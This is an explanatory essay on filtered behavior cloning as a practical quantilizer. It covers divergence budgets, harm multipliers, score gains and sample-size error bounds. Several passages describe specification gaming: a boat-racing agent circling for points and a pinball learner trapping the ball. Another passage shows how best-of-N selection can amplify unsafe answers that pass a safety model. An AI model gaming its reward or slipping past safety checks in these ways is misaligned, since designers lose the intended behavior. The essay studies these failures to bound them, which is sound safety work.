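# The sample-size cost of imitating only the best demonstrations

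## Imitating only the best demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator, usually a person, doing it. Each recording of the task from start to finish is a demonstration, such as one game of chess or one attempt to steer a robot arm to a cup and lift it. The simplest method is behavior cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's actions. The model receives the situation the demonstrator faced at some moment and predicts what the demonstrator did next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the true action more probable. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. The system acts by sampling from those probabilities.

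People differ in skill, and even skilled people have bad days, so a large collection of demonstrations contains a good deal of mediocre work. An obvious remedy is to learn only from the good demonstrations. The engineer gives each recording a quality score (the result of the game, the player's rating, or a reward computed from what happened), keeps the top-scoring fraction p, and runs behavior cloning on that fraction alone. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, call this top-% behavior cloning. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it percentile behavior cloning and writes the filter as a weight in the training objective, so that a recorded step counts fully if its demonstration's outcome reached a threshold and not at all otherwise.

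The method is crude and very common. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe behavior cloning on curated or filtered data as the predominant way to fine-tune language models and a standard way to train control policies. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, started with nearly 5 million recorded human games of the strategy game StarCraft II and used only those by players with a ladder rating above 3500, the top 22%, which left about 1.4 million. In language modeling, the demonstrator is often a model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) groups together STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, which fine-tune a model on answers that it or another model wrote, after dropping those that earned no reward. Roboticists tend to filter less strictly. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*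 (2026) cites a finding from RoboMimic, a study of robot manipulation, that removing just the worst demonstrations from a mixed human dataset can significantly improve the policy.

### Why not imitate everyone, or just maximize the score?

Imitating everyone gives roughly average performance. For example, a learner that perfectly copies a group of chess players blunders as often as the group does. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for an idealized learner with unlimited data. A randomly chosen expert from a group of varying ability answers each question, and the learner fits the answers perfectly. Its probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities. Because expected reward is linear in those probabilities, the learner's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, so at least one expert does as well or better.

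A model can exceed this ceiling without filtering. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games by players rated up to 1000, then sampled its moves at very low temperature, which makes it play its most probable move almost every time. It reached a rating of about 1500. Low temperature works like a majority vote among the players, which cancels blunders that different players make in different places. The same method produced no such jump with players rated up to 1500, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in the data. A majority vote keeps mistakes that most of the demonstrators share. Filtering can remove a shared mistake if some demonstrators avoid it and the score rewards them for doing so.

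Demonstrations are useful even when a score is available, because the score is nearly always a stand-in for what the designer wants. A reinforcement learner that searches for the highest-scoring behavior could exceed human performance, but it could also score well without doing what the designer intended. Carey (2019) collects some well-known cases in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its points by driving in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, and it never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew very long legs and fell over. In Carey's own experiments with a pinball video game, a reinforcement learner trapped the ball between two bumpers at the top of the table, where it could bounce and collect points indefinitely.

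Researchers call this specification gaming. It is hard to fix because the score may be a good measure of ordinary behavior. In the pinball games people play, more points usually mean better play. The correlation fails in unusual situations that people seldom reach, and a strong optimizer ends up in those situations because the highest scores are there.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 and presented it at an AAAI-16 workshop the following year. A quantilizer is an agent that starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected utility, and draws at random from the top fraction p. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. MIRI's *New paper* says such an agent behaves like "a compromise between a human and an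 expected utility maximizer".

At p = 1, the quantilizer acts exactly as the base distribution does. As the fraction p shrinks toward zero, it approaches the best-scoring action that the base distribution allows. A 10% quantilizer draws at random from the top-scoring tenth, in the proportions in which people would take those actions, rather than picking the single best one. Bizarre actions that people rarely take therefore stay fairly rare, and Taylor proved that the expected harm is at most 1/p times that of the base distribution, whatever the harm is.

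The quantilizer is an incomplete design for a working machine. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia-style entry on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the LessWrong forum, describes it as more a theoretical tool than something one could build. Nobody can write down the distribution of human behavior on an interesting task, but people can record a lot of that behavior. Carey describes quantilization as ordering the demonstrations by score, then imitating those in the top fraction. Training on filtered demonstrations is thus a practical approximation of a quantilizer, and it falls short of the ideal in a couple of ways.

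One difference is that Taylor's agent ranks actions by expected utility, while a filter ranks demonstrations by their outcomes, which can depend on luck. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, demonstrators make a single choice between a safe option that always pays 0.9 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability one in ten and otherwise nothing. Half of them choose each option. The only demonstrations that score 1 are the winning gambles, which make up 5% of the total, so keeping the top 5% leaves only gambles. A perfect imitator of that set always gambles and earns 0.1 on average, whereas the unfiltered demonstrators earned 0.5. A true quantilizer with the same p would have taken the safe option. The original example concerns policies that imitate whatever preceded a specified high return, but a filter has the same problem. The comparison with quantilizers is most apt in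 tasks where chance has little influence on the outcome, because the two rankings nearly agree there. Ranking by a long-run measure such as a player's rating also helps, since luck averages out over many games.

The other shortfall is statistical. Taylor's guarantee holds for an agent that draws from the exact top fraction of the exact base distribution, but an engineer has only a finite sample of behavior and a model that fits it imperfectly. Carey notes that behavior cloning in his own experiments only approximates the distribution to which the guarantee applies, so the trained system may fall short of the guarantee.

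### Ten thousand games

Some notation helps to keep the ideal and the approximation apart. Let D be the base distribution, the distribution of behavior from which all the demonstrations come, so that D(x) is the probability that a fresh recording would be the demonstration x. Let Q_p be the filtered distribution, which is D restricted to its top fraction p by score. Restricting D means discarding everything below the cutoff and scaling up the remainder until the probabilities again sum to one. Leaving ties at the cutoff aside,

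Q_p(x) = D(x)/p if x is in the top fraction, and Q_p(x) = 0 otherwise.

The engineer sees n demonstrations but never D or Q_p. Training on the best pn demonstrations, called the kept set, yields the learned policy, which approximates Q_p. The estimation error is the gap between the learned policy and Q_p that comes from having finitely many demonstrations.

To say how far Q_p lies from ordinary behavior one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a distribution Q relative to D is

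KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x)/D(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible demonstrations x. In words: draw a demonstration from Q, work out how many times more probable it is under Q than under D, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat; a divergence of one nat corresponds to a typical likelihood ratio of about 2.7. For the filtered distribution the calculation, made here directly from the definitions, takes one line. Every demonstration that Q_p can produce is exactly 1/p times as probable under Q_p as under D, so the average of the logarithm is log(1/p). This is the divergence budget. The order of the two distributions matters, because D gives some probability to poor demonstrations that Q_p rules out completely, and the divergence measured the other way round is infinite.

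Now take n = 10,000 recorded games of video pinball, each by a different person, with the final number of points as the quality score, and ignore luck. Suppose that 50 of the players discovered how to trap the ball between the bumpers, and that the trick put all 50 at the very top of the ranking. The designer, who wants a system that plays pinball properly, counts those games as failures. (The numbers are invented.)

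| Fraction kept (p) | Games in the kept set (pn) | Divergence budget, log(1/p) | Share of kept games that use the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 nats | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2.3 nats | 5% |
| 1% | 100 | 4.6 nats | 50% |

A faithful imitator of all the games would trap the ball about once in 200 games. After a 10% filter, it would do so once in 20, which the designer might accept for better play in the other 19. After a 1% filter, it would do so in half its games. This example is deliberately a worst case, since every bad game is ranked at the top, but a designer who doesn't know where the score is wrong can't rule it out.

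The second column matters because keeping fewer games also reduces the variety of situations in the data. Even a hundred games contain many separate decisions. The StarCraft II dataset of Mathieu and colleagues, for example, has 3.5 billion training observations in 2.8 million recorded episodes (one for each side of a game), or about 1,250 per episode. But the decisions within one game come from one player on one path through the game, so many of them are similar. Suppose the ball gets into some awkward position in one game out of fifty, equally often for strong and weak players. The full collection then contains about 200 examples of how to deal with it, the top 10% about 20, and the top 1% about two. A model that has seen only two examples will mostly be guessing when the position comes up again, however good those examples were.

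So lowering p has two drawbacks. It loosens the safety bound, because the policy may depart further from ordinary human behavior, by up to log(1/p) nats. It also leaves only pn demonstrations to learn from, which makes the learned policy a less accurate copy of Q_p. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* introduces a related method that discards individual actions of low estimated value, and it treats the choice of quantile as a tradeoff between bias (systematic error) and variance (error due to the particular data sampled). A strict filter removes the bias caused by mediocre actions but increases variance.

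More data makes good demonstrations less scarce but does not reduce the weakening of the safety bound. Keeping the top 1% uses up 4.6 nats whether the engineer starts with ten thousand games or ten million, but 1% of the larger collection is 100,000 games, and scarcity may no longer be much of a problem. Which of the two becomes the limit first therefore depends on n as well as p, on how hard the task is to learn, and on how much harm the demonstrators themselves do. In practice, an engineer needs to know how far p can be lowered, for a given number of demonstrations, before poor imitation rather than the weakened safety bound becomes the reason to stop.

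## How the safety bound weakens as the kept fraction shrinks

Start with a case in which data is never scarce. Given unlimited demonstrations and a model flexible enough to fit them, the learned policy equals Q_p, and lowering p costs nothing except safety. The definition of Q_p settles how much. Since Q_p(x) is either D(x)/p or zero, every demonstration x satisfies

Q_p(x) ≤ D(x)/p.

When the filter keeps only the best fraction p of demonstrations, no behavior becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it was among the demonstrators. Carey proves that this bound still holds when there are ties at the cutoff and the filter takes only as much of the tied group as needed to bring the total up to p.

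Now let h(x) be the harm that demonstration x does, in any unit, with h(x) never negative. The expected harm under Q_p is the sum of Q_p(x)h(x) over all x. Replacing each Q_p(x) with D(x)/p, which is at least as large, cannot reduce that sum, so

Σ Q_p(x) h(x) ≤ (1/p) Σ D(x) h(x).

Under the safety bound, keeping a fraction p of the demonstrations multiplies expected harm by at most 1/p. The derivation doesn't use the score, so the bound holds however poor the score is. No tighter bound is possible without knowing where the harm falls in the ranking. The pinball example met the bound exactly because all the bad games ranked at the top. The filter would have left their share unchanged if they had been spread evenly through the ranking, and would have removed them if they had all been at the bottom.

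For a failure that either happens or doesn't, if the demonstrators fail at rate f, Q_p fails at a rate of at most f/p. This bound reaches 100% when p = f, so it rules nothing out at that kept fraction or any smaller one. At p = 1%, it guarantees a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 only if the demonstrators fail at most once in 100,000 runs. That is hard to establish from records, because an engineer who finds no failures in 10,000 demonstrations can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At p = 1%, a rate that high would still allow Q_p to fail in 3% of runs.

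The bound is also relative to the demonstrators' behavior. Even at p = 1, a perfect imitator of the pinball players traps the ball as often as they do. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. A model writes N candidate answers, a learned safety model rejects some, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. The safety model lets a few unsafe answers through (contamination), and choosing by score can then favor those answers (amplification). If 1% of candidates are unsafe answers that pass the check and outscore every safe one, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. Wachi and colleagues prove a limit on amplification for any policy that stays close to the distribution of accepted answers. Staying close does not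 reduce contamination, just as imitating ordinary players does not reduce the harm they do.

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

A cleverer method than filtering might seem able to reach the same score at less risk. Taylor proved otherwise, and Carey restates the result in a form that makes its assumptions plain. Split true performance into the score and a hidden part, which covers everything the designer cares about but left out of the score. Assume that the demonstrators' hidden losses average no more than k. In Taylor's version the hidden part is never positive, so it is pure harm, and the safety bound gives

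expected true performance of Q_p ≥ expected score under Q_p − k/p.

Consider a rival policy that does only things the demonstrators sometimes do. Find the behavior whose probability it raises by the largest factor relative to D, and call that factor 1/p. Now suppose that this one behavior accounts for all the hidden harm. The demonstrators still lose k on average, but the rival loses k/p. Its worst-case loss therefore depends only on that largest factor. A designer who accepts a factor of 1/p gets the highest expected score by raising the best-scoring behaviors to the limit, starting from the top. These use up all the available probability after exactly the top fraction p, and the result is Q_p. (The theorem compares policies at a given p and leaves the choice of p open.)

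This argument only works if the rival sticks to behaviors that D produces, a condition that matters a good deal later. The assumption about the demonstrators' average loss doesn't limit how harmful a behavior can be if they never produce it. So if a policy gives such a behavior any probability, however small, its expected harm has no bound.

Carey points out that this defeats some plausible compromises between imitation and optimization. An agent might add a bonus for human-like behavior to its score and then always choose the action with the highest total. Where actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a robot's joint, any single action has probability zero under D, so always choosing it has no safety guarantee. Q_p avoids this problem because it spreads its probability over a slice of D, though a model trained on finitely many demonstrations may choose actions outside that slice.

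### Which hidden harms the bound covers

The restriction to non-negative harm excludes many real tasks. Suppose that 90% of demonstrators each do one unit of good and the top-scoring 10% each do nine units of harm, and that the score misses both effects. Across all demonstrators, the good and harm cancel out. A 10% filter keeps only the harmful group and loses nine units per run. The safety bound still holds if harm is counted separately from good, since average harm rises tenfold, from 0.9 to 9. But a designer who checked only the average net effect of ordinary demonstrations would have seen no sign of the loss.

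Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cover such cases. If hidden benefits can be as large as b per demonstration, the guaranteed performance falls by a further b(1 − p)/p, which is exactly the nine units in the example. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation of D keeps its guarantee, because the discarded demonstrations might contain enough good to offset any amount of harm in the kept ones.

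In a third case, hidden harm has a ceiling but hidden benefit doesn't. Filtering is then a poor choice on worst-case grounds, because every kept demonstration might do the maximum harm while benefits among the discarded ones offset that harm in the average. A pure score-maximizer risks no more than that same maximum and gets a higher score, while imitating all the demonstrations limits the expected hidden loss to k.

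The bound applies to Carey's pinball task but not to the simulated hopping robot. In pinball, the hidden part is a penalty for time the ball spends trapped, which can only subtract from the score. The robot's score measures how far it leans forward, while the designer wants it to stay up and cover distance. A run with little lean may be worth far more than its score, so the theory gives no guarantee for filtering.

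In its summary of Taylor's paper, MIRI acknowledges a related weakness in quantilizers, which behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If people's actions do a lot of harm and even more good, the bound allows up to 1/p times the harm and doesn't guarantee any minimum amount of good.

The same summary lists repeated games as a problem. The factor 1/p applies to a single run. Harms that add up across runs still rise at most 1/p-fold in total, but a harm that requires a combination of runs can rise by much more. For example, two independent runs both land in D's top tenth 1% of the time under D and always under Q_p at p = 10%, so a harm that depends on the pair can become 100 times as likely. With m runs, the factor is (1/p)^m. This is a reason to rank whole demonstrations rather than single actions. A policy that picks independently from the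 top tenth at each of 20 moves could make a particular sequence of moves 10²⁰ times as likely as it was among the demonstrators.

### What selection buys

In return for the extra risk, the kept demonstrations have higher scores. How much higher depends on the shape of the score distribution, and the normal distribution is a convenient reference point. Measure scores in standard deviations from the average, and let z_p be the cutoff that a fraction p of demonstrations exceed. The mean score above the cutoff is the integral of t·φ(t) from z_p upward, divided by p, where φ is the normal density. Because the derivative of φ(t) is −t·φ(t), the integral is just φ(z_p), and

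mean score of the kept set = φ(z_p)/p.

At p = 10% the cutoff is 1.28, the density there is 0.175, and the mean is 1.75 standard deviations above average. The table gives the results for four fractions, with the harm multiplier and the amount of data that a kept set of fixed size requires. (All the figures follow from the formulas in this section.)

| Fraction kept (p) | Divergence budget (nats) | Harm multiplier (1/p) | Gain in score (standard deviations) | Demonstrations needed to keep 1,000 |
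|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 2 | 0.80 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 10 | 1.75 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 100 | 2.67 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 1,000 | 3.37 | 1,000,000 |

Discarding the worse half of the demonstrations raises the average quality of those kept by 0.80 standard deviations and doubles the permitted harm. Shrinking the kept fraction from 1% to 0.1% raises average quality by only 0.70 standard deviations, but increases the permitted harm tenfold.

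Returns can diminish like this even if scores aren't normal. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if scores under D are sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution, then a policy at KL divergence K from D can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations (or a slightly different unit of spread if the distribution isn't normal). For Q_p this limit is √(2 log(1/p)), which is 3.03 at p = 1%, compared with an actual gain of 2.67 when scores are normal.

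In the case of a filter, the ceiling also follows from the density-ratio bound, by a shorter route than Mroueh's general proof. Let Z be the standardized score. Sub-Gaussian scores are those for which the average of e^(λZ) under D is at most e^(λ²/2), for every λ. Under Q_p that average can be at most 1/p times as large. The exponential curves upward, so e raised to λ times the mean of Z cannot exceed the mean of e^(λZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

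mean of Z under Q_p ≤ log(1/p)/λ + λ/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log(1/p)), where it equals √(2 log(1/p)). A better training algorithm cannot get past this limit. Mroueh notes that only a base distribution with fatter tails, one in which outstanding scores are less rare, allows a larger gain.

A coarse score can make strict filtering pointless. Suppose the score records only whether a game was won, and players win half their games. Keeping 10% then means choosing at random among the winning games, which gives the same filtered distribution as p = 50%. The divergence is still 0.69 nats and the harm multiplier is still 2, but four-fifths of the winning games are wasted.

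All these gains are in the score, and the gain in true performance may be smaller. If score and true performance are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, true performance improves by half the figure in the table. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the score as true value plus an independent error and consider only the cases above a cutoff, as a filter does. If the error has a heavy enough tail compared with the true value, the average true value of the selected cases falls back to the unfiltered average as the cutoff rises, because extreme scores usually come from extreme errors. A very strict filter then selects for scoring mistakes and does not improve true performance, while the permitted harm keeps growing. Kwa and colleagues find that the average true value instead rises indefinitely if the error is sufficiently light-tailed and true value has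 no upper limit.

If an engineer knows roughly how accurate the score is, a smaller multiplier applies. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the score over D. By the definition of Q_p and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the kept demonstrations is at most s/√p. At p = 1% this is ten times s, whereas the multiplier for unrestricted harm is one hundred. The multiplier is smaller because squaring gives large errors more weight, so a modest s already rules out many of the rare, large errors that the general bound has to allow for.

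No method can improve much on the square root in the worst case. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study methods that use an imperfect score to choose among a language model's answers. They measure a target policy's concentration by the average ratio of its probabilities to the base model's, which is 1/p for Q_p. For any limit 1/p of at least 16 on this ratio, they prove that every method can fall short of some target policy within the limit by at least s/(4√p).

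### Why nats make small fractions look cheap

Filtering makes every kept demonstration more likely by the same factor, so the average log-likelihood ratio that defines the divergence budget is also the maximum (ties aside). The exponential of the budget therefore gives the harm multiplier, which is 100 for a budget of 4.61 nats.

For other policies the conversion fails. If people take a catastrophic action once in a billion runs, a policy that takes it in 1% of runs and otherwise behaves exactly like people makes the catastrophe ten million times as likely. Yet its KL divergence from D is only 0.15 nats, less than a quarter of the divergence caused by discarding the worse half of the demonstrations. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if a quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution under the base policy, some other policy can make its average arbitrarily high while staying within any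 KL limit, however small. They focus on the KL penalty that developers commonly use when training language models against a learned reward, but the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. A limit on KL divergence therefore gives no safety bound unless something else limits the ratio of probabilities, as filtering does.

Two methods with the same worst-case ratio can have different KL divergences from D. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n candidates from D and uses the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method's KL divergence from D is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. The paper's formula for the resulting distribution also implies that no output becomes more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same harm multiplier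 as a 1% filter, but its KL divergence is about one nat lower. Its average score is also slightly lower, as Taylor's theorem implies. For normally distributed scores, it averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the filter averages 2.67.

The logarithm is misleading for filters too, even though the conversion is exact. Each halving of p adds 0.69 nats, but later halvings raise the ceiling on harm by much more. The first, from 100% to 50%, raises it from 1 to 2 times the demonstrators' level, while the tenth, from about 0.2% to 0.1%, raises it from 512 to 1,024 times. The data requirement grows in the same way. To keep 1,000 demonstrations, the first halving requires collecting 1,000 more, and the tenth requires another 512,000.

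## How imitation error grows as the training set shrinks

The safety bound and the score gains both apply to Q_p itself. But behavior cloning has to reconstruct Q_p from pn recordings, and it does so less accurately as p falls.

### From recordings to a policy

Behavior cloning treats each kept demonstration as a series of pairs, each made up of a situation x and the action a taken there. Let π(a|x) be the probability that a policy π gives to that action. Training minimizes the log loss, which is the sum, over all pairs in the kept set, of

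log( 1/π(a|x) ).

A pair adds a lot to this sum if the policy gave a low probability to the demonstrator's action. The environment's responses don't depend on the policy, so minimizing the log loss means choosing the policy that makes the kept demonstrations, taken together, most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and statisticians know a good deal about how its error depends on sample size.

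Some of the error comes from situations that are missing from the kept set. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a learner that copies the observed frequencies of actions wherever it has data and acts at random everywhere else. With perfect demonstrations, all its losses come from situations it has no data for. A neural network can do better than random in those situations by generalizing from similar ones, but there is no data to correct it if it generalizes wrongly.

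Other situations are in the kept set, but too rarely to estimate accurately how often good players choose each option. Suppose good players choose some option 20% of the time. With 400 examples of the choice, the estimated frequency is typically off by about 2 percentage points. A 1% filter would leave four examples, and the typical error would be 20 points.

A flexible network can also memorize a small dataset. After many passes, it fits incidental details of particular recordings and predicts new ones less well. With little data, it can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) cloned human play of 3D video games at 20 frames per second. People hold a key down for many frames, so a model can predict most key presses by repeating the last one, without using the image on the screen. Yue and colleagues saw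 this problem clearly with little data, and they greatly reduced it with a larger dataset and a redesigned output stage.

When an imitation policy acts on its own, one error can lead to others, because a wrong action may put it in a situation that no demonstrator reached. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a policy cloned from 80,000 time steps of human play at a tabletop game in which each player steers a peg to hit a ball. The policy learned to track the ball, but once a collision pushed its peg somewhere unfamiliar, the peg drifted to the wall and stayed there.

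### Bounds on the error

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure the gap between the learned policy and its target by the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over whole demonstrations, this is

D_H²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )².

It is zero when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no demonstration in common. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| the number of policies in it, and δ the probability of an unusually misleading sample. Foster and colleagues prove a bound for n demonstrations and don't discuss filtering. Replacing n with pn gives

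D_H²(learned policy, Q_p) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/(pn), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The term log|Π| measures how much there is to learn. For example, if a game has 100 distinct situations with four possible actions in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies that always act the same way in the same situation, and log|Π| is about 139. With the 10,000 pinball games from earlier and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.028 without a filter and 0.28 with a 10% filter. With a 1% filter it is 2.8, which is more than the largest possible distance, so the bound guarantees nothing.

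The lost reward depends on whether the target policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Let R be the largest total reward possible in one run, with the total never negative. For a deterministic target, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

lost reward ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/(pn),

where the lost reward is the target's expected reward minus the learned policy's. Halving p therefore doubles the bound.

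No learning method can do fundamentally better. Foster and colleagues prove that for tasks of H steps, with up to one unit of reward per step, any method given m demonstrations loses at least cH/m on average in some task, where c is a fixed constant. A simple case (not their construction) shows where the 1/m comes from. Suppose a situation comes up in one run out of m and offers two actions, and the wrong one forfeits the whole reward R. A set of m demonstrations will miss the situation about 37% of the time. The learner must then guess and is wrong half the time, so it loses about 0.18R/m per run on average.

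If the target policy makes random choices, the error shrinks more slowly. The bound becomes

lost reward ≤ A σ √( log(|Π|/δ)/(pn) ) + B R log(pn) · log(|Π|/δ)/(pn),

where A and B are constants and σ measures how much the demonstrator's random choices matter. To calculate σ², take the difference at each step between the expected future reward after the chosen action and the average over the actions the demonstrator might have chosen. Square it, average over runs, and add up the steps. If the demonstrator varies only between equally good actions, σ is zero. It is never more than the standard deviation of the total reward.

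With enough data the first term dominates, and it falls only as 1/√(pn). Foster and colleagues show that this rate is also unavoidable. For any σ² between H and H², there are tasks in which every method has at least a one-in-eight chance of losing a constant times σ/√m, even if it can ask the demonstrator for advice during training. The square root arises because frequencies are hard to estimate. It takes on the order of 10,000 examples to tell whether someone takes a good option 50% or 51% of the time, and a hundred times as many to detect a difference one-tenth as large.

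Q_p will usually be random in this sense because it mixes the behavior of many people who act differently in the same situation, so the slower rate is the one to expect from filtered human data.

Both bounds depend on the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many decisions each one contains. Older analyses included an extra factor of H for errors that compound over a run. Foster and colleagues show that training with the log loss avoids this factor when the same parameters control every step, as they do in most neural networks. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the normalized loss. The loss did increase with length in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex policy.

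### What the bounds assume

If the set Π doesn't contain the target, the bounds acquire an extra term that more data cannot reduce. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a simulated robot trained to roll a ball into a target area. With a standard-sized network, success stayed low and didn't improve predictably with more demonstrations, but with a larger network it improved regularly.

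Blending demonstrators makes this condition harder to meet. Suppose half the players in the kept set always attack and half always defend. A policy that responds only to the current moment will switch between the styles mid-game, which none of the players did. To reproduce Q_p, the policy also needs the earlier moves, so it can continue in the style it started with.

The kept demonstrations must also be independent draws from the target. Ranking them barely affects their independence, because once the cutoff is fixed, the demonstrations above it are independent draws from the part of D above it. Repeated demonstrators are a bigger problem. If the filter ranks by player rating, 1,000 kept games might come from 20 people, and would then represent the variety of good play less well than 1,000 games by 1,000 people.

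Luck causes a more basic problem when demonstrations are filtered by outcome, because it violates Foster and colleagues' assumption that the demonstrations came from following the target policy in the real environment. In the earlier gambling example, every run in Q_p is a win, which no policy can achieve, and a perfect imitator of the kept actions wins only 10% of the time. The imitator's squared Hellinger distance from Q_p is 2 − 2√0.1, or about 1.37, and more data does not reduce it. In longer tasks, filtering by outcome also tends to remove runs in which a good player had to cope with bad luck. Ranking demonstrations by player rating largely avoids both problems.

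### A rule for the cost of discarding data

The bounds are for the worst case and contain quantities that nobody can measure for a large neural network, so it helps to have a simpler rule. Suppose that imitation error falls as m^(−α) when the number of demonstrations m grows, with α a constant that depends on the task. Keeping a fraction p of the demonstrations then multiplies the error by

(pn)^(−α) / n^(−α) = p^(−α).

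At p = 1%, the error rises 100-fold if α = 1 (the rate for a deterministic demonstrator), 10-fold if α = 0.5 (the rate for a random one), and only 1.6-fold if α = 0.1. The rule covers only the error that more data would remove, and it leaves out any difference in quality between the kept demonstrations and the rest.

Researchers have measured exponents for several imitation tasks by varying the amount of data without selecting for quality. Yue and colleagues trained models on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of gameplay. For their largest model, the test loss (a measure of how poorly it predicted key presses in new recordings) closely followed

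1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336,

where D is the number of video frames. The constant 1.111 is a floor due to unpredictability in human play. With the full dataset of 500 million frames, the loss above the floor is about 0.018, and with 6% of the data it is about 0.035. Discarding 94% of the recordings at random thus roughly doubles the reducible part of the loss, but raises the total by less than 2%.

The exponents for robots vary more. Xu and colleagues trained simulated robots on three precision tasks and fitted power laws to the failure rate. The exponent was 0.72 for inserting a peg with 10 mm of clearance, 0.19 with 4 mm, and 0.06 for stacking the narrowest blocks they tested. In *UniWAM* (2026), a robot model's average task completion in unfamiliar settings rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot training data to 0.67 with 5,000 hours. If the shortfall from full completion follows a power law,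 those two points imply an exponent of about 0.23.

For comparison, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) cites a data exponent of 0.076 for language models. It also reports exponents of 0.03 to 0.31 from *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), but those describe how loss falls with computing power, so they can't be used in the rule for p.

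The table applies the rule to the measured values. The *KlaskTron-IL* exponent comes from the two ends of an experiment described below.

| Source | Task | Measure of error | α | Error multiplier at p = 10% | Error multiplier at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Inserting a peg, 10 mm clearance | Failure rate | 0.72 | 5.2 | 28 |
| Yue and colleagues | 3D video games | Test loss above the floor | 0.23 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
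| *UniWAM* | Robot tasks in unfamiliar settings | Shortfall in task completion | 0.23 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| *KlaskTron-IL* | Tabletop ball game | Unpredicted variation in the expert's actions | 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Stacking the narrowest blocks | Failure rate | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Most of these exponents are well below the theoretical 0.5 to 1. One likely reason is that real tasks have a long tail of rare situations. Suppose the k-th most common situation occurs with frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). After m demonstrations, the learner has probably met the situations with frequencies above about 1/m, and the rest make up a share of play proportional to m^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 0.3, the exponent is 0.23, the same as for the video games. This is consistent with the theory, because log|Π| is enormous for such a task and the theoretical rate applies only once m is large compared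 with log|Π|.

When the exponent is small, a strict filter seems to add little error, but a small exponent can also be a sign that behavior cloning handles the task badly at any feasible dataset size. With α = 0.06, halving the failure rate would take about 100,000 times as many demonstrations.

Some tasks don't follow a power law. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) reports success rates of 27%, 44% and 100% for a robot trained on 50, 100 and 297 demonstrations. A curve fitted to the first two results would have badly underestimated the third. Cutting the full set to a third would have taken the robot from no failures in 100 trials to failing more than half the time.

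*KlaskTron-IL* found the opposite pattern. When synthetic training data increased from 80,000 to 5 million time steps, the policy went from predicting 44% of the variation in the expert's actions to predicting 67%, but its results in play stayed flat. The paper attributes this to compounding errors. *UniWAM*, by contrast, found that lower prediction error went with better performance on real robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls prediction error on held-out data a weak guide to success in use, and notes that an exponent depends on how researchers measure performance as well as on the model. It is therefore risky to use an exponent for prediction error to estimate how much a filter will hurt performance.

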